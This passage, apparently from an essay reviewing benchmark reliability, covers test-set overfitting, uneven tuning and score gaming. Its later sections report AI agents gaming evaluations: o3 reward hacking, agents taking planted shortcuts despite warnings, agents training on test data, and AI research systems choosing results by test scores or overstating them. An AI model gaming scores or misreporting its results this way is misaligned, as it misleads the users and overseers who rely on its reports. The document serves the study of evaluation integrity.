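Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests that used plain accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private scores was less than two points and about as likely to be negative as positive. One contest showed no large effect despite receiving 35,247 submissions. Even among the top tenth of entries in the four most popular contests, the public scores were off by at most about a point. Five contests had bigger differences, but these had very small test sets or flawed splits. In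 one, the public test set had 90 examples, and in another all the data came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as protection.

There was probably still some overfitting. Statistical tests showed more differences between public and private scores than chance would produce, especially among the best entries, though the differences were small. This is consistent with the overfitted entries that Chan and colleagues found. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, and contestants have a reason to distrust their public scores because they know the private score decides who wins. Researchers who publish results on ImageNet have less reason to worry about how they would score on a hidden test set.

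### Why people overfit so little

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may be running the Ladder without knowing it. If they use the test set only to check whether the latest method clearly beats the previous best, they ignore most of the information the attack depends on. The attacker learns a little from each of the 400 sheets, while a researcher who abandons a method because it didn't set a record learns almost nothing from its exact score.

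Another reason is that researchers tend to build similar models. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When a batch of test images is unusually easy for one model, it is also easy for similar models, so trying another variant adds little chance of a misleadingly high score. By the standard calculation, researchers can test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Automated search for model designs doesn't necessarily remove this protection. On CIFAR-10, 20 random designs from one such search agreed with each other 97.5% of the time.

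ImageNet's 1,000 classes also make overfitting harder. If a question has only two possible answers, an attacker who learns that one is wrong knows the other is right, but learning that a photograph doesn't show a terrier still leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, found that the number of submissions an attacker needs to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. An attacker can partly avoid this by starting with a good model and choosing only between its two likeliest labels for each image. Even so, their best attack on ImageNet gained only about 3% from 5,000 submissions. They doubt that a well-meaning researcher would carry out such an elaborate attack by accident.

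Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, ask how much information about the test set a model could contain. They imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and must now rebuild a model from a written description. If a short description is enough, the model can't depend on many details of the test images. For ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, they estimated that an expert who already knew AlexNet would need a 426-bit description, which holds about as much information as 426 characters of English. The correct label was missing from the model's top five guesses for 4.5% of the test images, and their calculation puts this error rate below 7.4% on new images. Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound this useful when thousands of teams have learned from each other's scores.

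### Tuning on the test set

Textbooks tell researchers never to choose a model's settings, such as its learning rate, using the test set, but a good deal of widely used code does this. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured the effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they trained a model with each of 30 random combinations of settings, then picked one winner by validation score and another by test score. The difference between the two winners' test accuracies is the inflation from tuning on the test set.

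On CIFAR-10, the average inflation was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, depending on the network's design. Repeating the experiment with different random splits and seeds typically changed the accuracy by 0.21 to 0.29 points. The inflation was larger on a small language task, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. There it was 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as large as the noise.

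Model rankings stayed exactly the same on three of the benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the same settings were best on both sets, so tuning on the test set gained nothing. Similarly, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. Overtuning means ending up with settings that look better on validation data but do worse on new data.

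Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to disclose test-set tuning. This makes sense if everyone tunes in the same way. But a researcher who tunes only the new method on the test set could produce a lead as big as the 0.08 points in Beckham's example.

Their experiment is also a mild form of reuse. Random search doesn't use one result to decide what to try next, and 30 attempts is not many. Each measurement covers a single search, while a benchmark's scores can influence a whole field for years. An agent that uses every score to plan its next experiment is closer to the situation theorists worry about.

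### When a benchmark reports several scores

Many benchmarks for language models report separate scores for several tasks, such as reasoning and translation, and users care about these tasks to different degrees. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that this can weaken the Ladder's protection.

The Ladder depends on few models setting a new record. Suppose that three models are tested on two tasks. The first has errors of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. The first model is best for someone who cares only about the first task, the second for someone who cares equally about both, and the third for someone who cares only about the second task. A leaderboard that serves all these users has to release information about all three models. The number of models that can be best for some user grows exponentially with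 the number of criteria.

For any fixed number of criteria, the test set must grow with log k, where k is the number of submissions, as it does for models fixed in advance. But once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the test set must grow with √k. Going from 100 submissions to a million triples log k but multiplies √k by 100.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked four real language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker takes two existing models and submits thousands of "routers", which randomly assign each question to one of the models. With single-score feedback, the attacker sees a router's overall score only when that score sets a record. With richer feedback, the attacker sees the router's score on each task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The attacker then combines the promising routers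 by majority vote, much like the random answer sheets.

The final router counted as a false winner if it ranked first on the questions used for feedback but not on held-out questions. This happened in 95% of trials with the richer feedback and 49% with a single score. None of the final routers deserved first place. Across benchmarks, the gap between the two kinds of feedback ranged from 99% versus 1% on HELM Lite to 88% versus 76% on LiveBench.

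The 49% shows that releasing only a single score isn't enough when the leaderboard announces every record, however small. On the HELM Capabilities benchmark, announcing only improvements of more than half a point cut false winners from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with the richer feedback. These were deliberate attacks, most of them with 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development has the same problem.

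### Do agents stay in the safe regime?

Agents can make submissions much faster than people. Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes in two days. At that rate, it would match the 5,000 submissions in Feldman and colleagues' attack in about two weeks. Agents can also read detailed feedback, such as a list of every example their model got wrong, and could learn far more from it than from a few task scores.

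According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if one competitor controls several accounts and each has its own Ladder, the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same could be true of a thousand agents that run in parallel and share their findings. The developers could avoid this by making all the agents share one Ladder, but each agent would then get even less feedback.

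In the most direct test so far, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gave research agents based on Claude Opus eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling. One experiment replaced the validation score with a single bit indicating whether the agent's new model was the best so far. These agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. If this holds more widely, developers can restrict feedback with little loss in performance. *FML-bench* (2026) found that a simple agent that greedily builds on each improvement did nearly as well as the best agent with a more complicated search strategy.

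Bertran and colleagues also tested Arora and Zhang's idea about short descriptions. One agent searched for a good method, a second summarized it in a very short prompt, and a third tried to rebuild it without seeing the validation data. Prompts of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) were enough to recover most of the performance. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough, even though the first agent had made about 30 unusual design choices. With eight tokens, performance was much worse.

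This is good evidence that the agents had found general methods instead of quirks of the validation set. The evidence is weaker for old benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. Unlike Arora and Zhang's sleeping expert, Claude has presumably learned from years of papers about those same images, so a short prompt may lead it to repeat choices that other researchers made using CIFAR-10 scores.

The agents' good behavior also depended on what the researchers asked for and allowed. The researchers normally told them to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. When the researchers instead gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. As the theory predicts, the false gains disappeared when a new agent had to rebuild the method from a short prompt. Because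 these agents had the data itself, what they did was closer to memorizing answers than to learning from repeated scores.

Even with one-bit feedback, the mathematical guarantee is modest. Bertran and colleagues calculated that with 50 submissions and 5,000 validation examples, the margin of error is 2.4 points for an agent's first model and 4.7 points for its seventh improvement. The same formula gives a margin of nearly seven points for 20 improvements in 700 attempts on 10,000 examples. Most gains in a run like Karpathy's are much smaller, so confirming them requires fresh data.

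Agents can overfit badly when the validation data are very limited. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent had to choose 32 tasks from a set of 107 so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on the full set. The agent developed its method using results from six models. Over 34 attempts, its validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but its error on a seventh model, whose results it never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. There are so many ways to choose 32 tasks from 107 that some will fit any six models almost perfectly.

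### Validation gaps on MLE-bench

On MLE-bench, agents can still overfit to the validation sets they make for themselves. Toledo and colleagues studied this in 2025 with search agents, which produce many candidate solutions and submit the one with the best validation score. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the agents had chosen by test score. It attributes this gap to agents gaming the validation scores they report themselves and using the same data to guide the search and choose the final entry. *ScienceFlow* (2026) adds that the gap can send the search in the wrong direction, presumably because an agent keeps building on a solution that only looked good.

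Those 9 to 13 points are not all overfitting. Choosing by test score favours lucky results as well as better solutions, so it would give higher test scores than choosing by validation score even if no agent had overfitted. Luck also raises Fregonara and colleagues' measure of inflation, which can never be negative. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests a further cause, which is still untested. When an agent makes several independent attempts, each may split the data differently, so their validation scores aren't comparable. With its own agent, *AIRA_2* found a smaller gap, about four percentile points, and little overfitting in the classical sense.

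In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), validation scores predicted the test outcome correctly only 72.2% of the time. The paper attributes this to differences between the datasets as well as overfitting.

One way to separate these causes is to run a fixed reference solution on both sets of data. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a collection of engineering problems, does this for a task on concrete buildings. From the development cases to the hidden ones, the agents' designs lost 0.107 more reward than the best-known designs did (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this extra loss was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden cases. So the agents probably fit their designs too closely to the development cases, but simply comparing their development and hidden scores would have exaggerated how much.

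### What changes when the score trains the agent

These experiments don't show what happens when developers train an agent on a score. Human researchers may avoid overfitting the test set partly because they ignore most results that don't set a record. The policy gradient, however, uses every attempt, and thousands of small changes add up in the agent's weights. In this respect, training is more like the attack with 400 answer sheets than like the Ladder.

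An agent that has to write a program for training a classifier may have few ways to store the answers to individual test questions, and training it on many different tasks would make storing them even harder. But the risk of adaptive overfitting should be greater if developers train an agent on one task for a long time and compute every reward from the same few thousand examples. Yang and colleagues trained their small model in much this way, and without scores on other examples, nobody can tell how much of its large gains came from adaptive overfitting.

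## How uneven tuning and picking the best run produce false gains

A new method can appear to beat an old one even when nobody has overfitted the test set. Two runs of the same training program with different random seeds end with slightly different scores. If a researcher runs a new method many times and reports the best run, but runs the baseline only once, the new method will usually score higher even if it is no better.

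### The best of 20 runs

Suppose that repeated runs of a method have an average accuracy of 93%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected lead of the best of n runs over the average is

E[best of n] − average = 0.3 × cₙ

where cₙ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 runs, cₙ is about 1.87 and the lead is about 0.56 points. The chance of beating an identical baseline is even easier to work out. With 20 runs of the "new" method and one of the baseline, each of the 21 runs is equally likely to come first, so the baseline wins only one time in 21.

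| Runs of the new method | Expected lead of the best run | Chance of beating one run of an identical baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.35 points | 83% |
| 20 | 0.56 points | 95% |
| 100 | 0.75 points | 99% |

The lead from 20 runs is seven times the 0.08 points in Beckham's example of a meaningless record.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of variation on five tasks, including CIFAR-10, and found that a normal distribution fits it well. They changed one source of randomness at a time and trained each model 200 times. Redrawing the training and test examples from the same data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights usually caused less than half as much variance. The overall variation was about as large as a typical published improvement.

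A lucky training run may produce a network that really is slightly better than those from other runs, so its score could stay high on new test images. But anyone who trains the method again should expect an average result.

Unlike a gain from picking the best run, a gain from tuning survives a rerun, because a better learning rate improves most future runs. It becomes a false gain when the researcher credits it to the new method, although the baseline would have improved just as much with the same tuning. In practice, a researcher's 20 attempts often differ in both settings and seeds, so the best run benefits from both good settings and a lucky seed.

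### Old methods with good settings

Researchers can find such gains by tuning the old methods properly. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) did this for metric learning in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together so that a program can find, for example, other photographs of the same species of bird. They compared 14 methods from 2006 to 2019. They gave every method the same network and 50 rounds of automated search for good settings, with validation data kept separate from the test set. They then trained each method ten times with its best settings and averaged the results.

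Many papers had reported that their new methods more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. When all the methods were tuned equally, the contrastive loss was the most accurate on a collection of bird photographs. The closest match it found was the right species for 68.1% of images, compared with 67.5% for ArcFace, from 2019. Newer methods won on the other two collections by modest margins. The best scored 85.5% on cars and 76.2% on online products, compared with 81.8% and 73.1% for the contrastive loss.

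The old methods had looked so bad partly because of one 2016 paper. Its code used only a small fraction of the image pairs available at each training step, and it set one important value to 1 when about 0.1 works best. Most later authors copied its low scores for the old methods instead of rerunning them. Another widely cited paper used a stronger network than its competitors had. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7% on the bird images, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network.

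Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had a similar problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for this task. They asked authors for missing code and data and waited 30 days for a reply, but could reproduce only seven of the papers. They then tried 35 combinations of settings for each of several simple baselines, such as recommending what similar users liked. They ran the neural methods with the best settings the original authors had reported for the same data.

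Simple baselines often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh clearly beat the simple baselines but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. On one dataset, the best method was to recommend the most popular items to everyone. Its top five recommendations included the user's item 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network. The network's inventors had not included this baseline and did not say how they tuned the ones they did include. A longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches.

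A weak baseline can distort later comparisons even if no one copies its score. If the first neural method beats only a badly tuned baseline, and researchers then compare new networks only with earlier networks, a series of records can all fall below what a well-tuned simple method could achieve.

Even when every method gets the same amount of tuning, which one does better can depend on the dataset. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven kinds of generative adversarial network, or GAN, on four image collections. In a GAN, one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The researchers tried 100 random combinations of settings for each kind on each collection, then retrained the best version with 50 different seeds. None of the newer kinds consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. But a variant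 called WGAN-GP did much better than that version on celebrity faces (30.0 against 55.0 on a measure where lower is better) and much worse on handwritten digits (20.3 against 6.8). A researcher who tested only one of these two collections could have concluded either that WGAN-GP was a large improvement or that it was a step backward.

Lucic and colleagues also calculated how the best score changes as a researcher tries more settings. A worse method could beat a better one if it had a larger tuning budget, so the best score is weak evidence about a method when the number of attempts isn't reported. They recommend reporting the distribution of best scores for a fixed budget.

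*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 surveys of evaluation problems across machine learning. The surveys repeatedly found unequal tuning budgets and unequal networks, in areas that had little else in common. In information retrieval, for instance, a non-neural method from 2004 outperformed every neural approach developed through 2019. On some clinical data, ordinary logistic regression did as well as deep networks. The fault is widespread, but we can't infer from these surveys what share of papers have it, because researchers tend to write such surveys where they already suspect a problem.

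### Optimizers and reasoning models

The same faults appear in more recent work on language models. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers have used one called AdamW, though many papers claim that newer optimizers train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with between 130 million and 1.2 billion weights.

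One study compared optimizers after tuning each of them separately, because using the same settings for all of them can be unfair. For example, the best weight decay is about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. On the smaller models, the researchers changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and continued until nothing helped. A full search on the largest models would have taken too much compute, so they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones.

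Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a model with 100 million weights train up to twice as fast, so a weak baseline alone could account for a claimed doubling of speed. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW. Soap's original tests used a separately tuned baseline, and the speedup they reported, 1.4 times, was the closest of the original claims to what Wen and colleagues found.

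Some of the improvement was real. Optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix, instead of adjusting each weight separately, were consistently about 1.3 times as fast on the smaller models. At 1.2 billion weights, they were only about 1.1 times as fast, and their average results on other language tests were no longer better. A parallel study ranked the optimizers differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute largely to its use of less data per training step. Even a careful re-test can therefore favour some methods because of the conditions it holds fixed. Musgrave and colleagues had similarly found that one of the worst-performing methods they tested caught up with the others when they used more images per step.

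For language models, chance also affects the test itself. A model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can solve a maths problem on one attempt and fail on the next. This matters most on small benchmarks such as AIME 2024, a contest with 30 questions, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran a small open model from DeepSeek on AIME 2024 ten times. Its average score was 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. By the formula above, the best of 20 runs would score about 37.7%. This is slightly higher than the average score of the best improved version they tested, so a researcher could match the improvement by rerunning the original model and reporting its best score.

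Several groups had used reinforcement learning to improve this DeepSeek model. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks for its Open-RS series. In the re-test, the three Open-RS versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, none significantly better than the original. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, where the original model scored 22.3%.

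Reinforcement learning clearly helped models that had not already learned to reason from another model's worked solutions, so these results do not mean that it fails in general. One model with seven billion weights rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 maths problems, though its maker's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, with the best sampling settings for each model. They also found that the same model's average score could differ by up to eight points between computing clusters, so researchers should compare models on identical hardware and software. Repeated runs on a 30-question benchmark reduce the noise from variation in a model's answers, but they can't show how the model would do on 30 different questions.

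### Fairer comparisons

Equal tuning budgets help with weak baselines, and repeated runs reduce the effect of luck. But an equal budget still favours methods with few settings to tune. Lucic and colleagues consider this fair, because users would have the same difficulty tuning the other methods. An equal budget also doesn't account for tuning done before the comparison began, which may have given a popular method years of extra tuning.

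Researchers also need a rule for deciding when one method has won. Bouthillier and colleagues propose running methods A and B in pairs, with a new random division of the data for each pair, and counting how often A scores higher:

P(A > B) = pairs in which A wins / all pairs

If the methods are equally good, the probability that A beats B in a given comparison is 0.5. The paper recommends declaring A better only if the confidence interval for this probability has a lower end above 0.5 and an upper end above 0.75. The first condition rules out chance as a likely explanation, and the second makes it harder to claim a win too small to matter. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, A needs an average lead of about 0.29 points to win 75% of the time.

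In simulations, comparing one run of each method and requiring a lead as big as a typical published improvement gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs but requiring the same lead reduced false positives to under 5%, but missed about 90% of improvements. The required lead stayed at about two standard deviations, even though more runs made the averages more precise. The probability rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of improvements.

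The most thorough comparison repeats the whole search for settings before every run, because luck also affects the search. When Bouthillier and colleagues did this, 100 runs took 1,070 hours. Searching once and repeating only the training took 21 hours. This faster method was less accurate, but it improved considerably when they varied the data and all the random choices in training. Many researchers vary only the starting weights, which takes just as long and gives a much worse estimate.

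### What AI scientist systems choose to report

An agent can run many more experiments than a person, so it has more opportunities to pick a lucky one. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers about it. They looked for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, reporting only flattering metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

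Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have been in the underlying language models' training data. The program receives a row of coloured shapes and must accept or reject it according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol". Because they wrote the rules and labels, they could build datasets in which each failure would leave a recognisable trace.

To test how AI research systems choose benchmarks, researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, and asked each system to choose four. In most cases Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly when it saw only the names. When it also saw the state-of-the-art score for each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest fifth rose from 18% to 47%.

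To detect training on test data, researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that hadn't trained on those labels should then score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither of the two systems tested trained on the test data, but three runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% and another reported 97%. In those runs, it used a smaller sample of the data or invented its own, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

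To test how the systems chose metrics, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and corrupted the labels so that scores looked worse on one of them. They found no clear evidence that either system hid the worse result. Agent Laboratory's choice depended largely on which measure the instructions listed first, while The AI Scientist v2 often reported both and sometimes substituted measures of its own.

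Selection after the fact was a clearer problem. Both systems try several experiments and use a language model to choose the most promising. Luo and colleagues call this step a reward function, though it does not train the model. They took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. In the original version, an experiment that did well in training and validation also did well on the test. In the altered version, they reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else alone. They then asked each system to choose, ten times per project:

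| System | Experiment, by training and validation results | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore used test scores to choose what to report. Choosing the experiment with the best test score inflates the reported result in the same way as choosing the best of 20 runs. Some caution about the altered experiments would still be reasonable, since good validation results with terrible test results might indicate a bug.

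The scaffold is at least partly the cause, because the developers let the selecting model see the test scores. The study does not show whether training on scores would strengthen this behavior. Both systems also used models that are now well behind the best available.

Readers would have trouble spotting the problem, because a finished paper can leave out the experiments that scored worse. Luo and colleagues asked another language model to look for the four failures in a mix of sound and flawed projects, some of which they had altered by hand. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

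### Rerunning the winners

Developers can avoid some of this by having the agent submit its training code, which an automatic grader would rerun with new seeds. The reward would be the average score, so the agent would gain nothing by trying 20 seeds and submitting the best result.

The grader would have to choose the random seeds itself, since an agent could otherwise hard-code the seed that scored best. It would also have to limit computing time, because code that trains 20 networks and keeps the best could otherwise win just by using more of it. The grader would need the agent's training code, whereas agents on MLE-bench submit a file of predictions.

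The number of extra runs depends on how many attempts the grader reruns. Karpathy's agent made about 700 five-minute attempts and kept about 20. Rerunning each of those 20 ten times would add 200 runs, about 29%, if the grader saved the current best version's results and compared each new version with them. Rerunning every attempt ten times would add 7,000 runs. In practice the number would be somewhere in between, because the grader would also have to rerun changes that looked good at first and then failed.

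Rerunning only the best attempt saves less compute in reinforcement learning, because every score in a group affects the weights. With eight attempts per task, rerunning the winner ten times would increase the number of training runs from eight to 18. If the winner turned out to be lucky, the second-best attempt would replace it, and that one might have been lucky too. Rerunning all eight attempts ten times would avoid this, but would bring the total to 88 runs.

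Smaller gains take many more runs to confirm. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, each method needs eight runs for a true lead of 0.3 points to equal two standard errors, a common rough threshold for ruling out chance. For a lead of 0.1 points, each method needs 72 runs. These take six hours per method when a run lasts five minutes, but they would be impractical for a large language model that takes weeks to train.

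Reruns also don't correct for weak baselines. If an agent tunes its new method 700 times and doesn't tune the baseline, the new method will keep its lead no matter how many new seeds are run. The grader would have to tune the baseline with a similar budget before giving credit for a new idea, but it could do this once per task and reuse the result for every attempt.

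## Raising the score without improving the method

Lucky runs and weak baselines can produce false gains even when everyone is honest. People and agents also game scores, either knowingly or because they never check whether a higher score means a better method. Much of this happens alongside real improvement.

### Baidu's extra submissions

The organizers of the ImageNet contest ran a server that scored entries on the test images and allowed each team two submissions a week. A team from the Chinese internet company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, according to the organizers' notice (ImageNet, 2015). The rules allowed fewer than 50 submissions in that period, and the team made more than 40 over five days in March.

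The extra submissions let Baidu's team pick the best of many nearly identical programs and use test scores to decide what to develop next. The organizers called the first advantage "small but potentially significant", and the differences between the top teams were also small. Baidu's error rate in May was 4.58%, compared with Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94% (AIwire, 2015). The organizers did not estimate how much of this lead came from breaking the submission limit. Since people usually gain little by reusing a large test set, Baidu's network was probably among the best of its time anyway.

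The organizers asked the team to stay out of the contest for 12 months. The team apologized for what it called a mistake. But in a letter to staff that circulated online, Baidu (2015) said the team's leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. AIwire reported that Baidu then dismissed the leader.

### Stolen answers in a pet-adoption contest

A more blatant case came from a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly people would adopt the animals listed on PetFinder.my, a Malaysian website. The winning team scored 0.912 out of 1 and received $10,000. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Benjamin Minixhofer, a teenager who had come sixth, exposed the cheating after volunteering to help the website use the winning programs. Nine months after the contest ended, he found that the first-place program contained disguised answers to the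 test, which the team had probably copied from the web.

The team had used only some of the answers, to keep its score believable. Minixhofer calculated that without those answers the program would have scored about 0.43 and placed about 100th. Kaggle permanently banned the team member it considered mainly responsible, who also lost a job at a software company. The team member wrote in an apology that "it was never about the money but rather about the Kaggle points". This fits Nguyen's idea of value capture well.

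Contest organizers can also disqualify people whose conduct is more debatable. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) reports that the organizers of a contest to detect manipulated videos disqualified top teams over their use of outside data, and that many people online thought the decision was unfair.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

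Companies can also inflate a score without breaking any rules. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of votes against its rival.

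*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test many unreleased models privately and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. The researchers counted ten private models from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories.

To measure what a company could gain, researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to a leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that could publish either score would choose the higher one. With the same margin of error, the best of 20 identical copies would score about 19 points above their average.

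Real variants also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. In their simulation, a company that tested 20 variants could expect its best score to be about 50 points higher than if it had submitted only one.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed the size of this effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the gains of 100 points or more in an earlier version of the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said even this would disappear as new users voted on the released model.

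In a companion note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena also distinguished between choosing a lucky score and choosing a better model. It thinks part of a benchmark's job is to help companies choose the better model. That is reasonable, but "better" here means better at winning votes on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When 70% of the mixture came from the arena, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to the arena itself.

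LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the resulting score would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought LMArena's first public reply had missed the main problem, which is that companies have a reason to game the ranking if they can quietly discard low scores. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the arena, and LMArena was defending its own ranking.

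### How often agents game research tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and in at least 30% of its runs on the research tasks in RE-Bench. The rate may be higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the entire scoring program there. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans for gaming a task was what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times.

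METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, and paid more for higher scores. It knows of only one person who gamed a task as o3 did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally saw them do this. It suspects that people without those options might have behaved more like o3.

Ordinary research code can give an agent many ways to game its score. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which an agent tried to improve published results on 12 scientific tasks, using the original code and data. The agent gamed the evaluation severely on five of the tasks. The researchers saw four kinds of gaming: reporting results on a favorable part of the test set, using test data to choose a method, changing the metric, and writing final answers directly into the code. Some of this may have been carelessness, because many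 of the projects had no clear metric or no fixed division between training and test data. With only 12 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of severe gaming runs from about 15% to 72%.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted an optional shortcut in each of three prediction tasks. The shortcut raised the score on the public test set but did not help on hidden data. Seven agents attempted the tasks repeatedly, and two language models judged whether each run had gamed the score. On average, they judged that 57.1% of runs had, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents often recognized what they were doing. For six of the seven, another language model found signs of awareness in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had called gaming.

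The rate depended heavily on the task. It was 82.5% when the same people or devices could appear in both the training and test data, which let an agent look up a value instead of predicting it. It was 16.3% when the labels were coin flips and no honest method could do better than 50%. A data scientist might reasonably look up values if the same customers were going to return. The basic instructions also asked only for a high public score. But in half of the runs, the instructions warned against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Most of the decrease came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

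Some agents follow the rules on most tasks but break them on one. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents have to raise a language model's benchmark scores by training it further. All the agents knew that they must not train on test data, and they mostly found other data. However, GPT-5.1 Codex Max gamed one benchmark, which tests whether models can call software functions, with three of the four language models it was given to improve. It seems to have often been unaware that it was breaking a rule.

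### A real speedup and a false one

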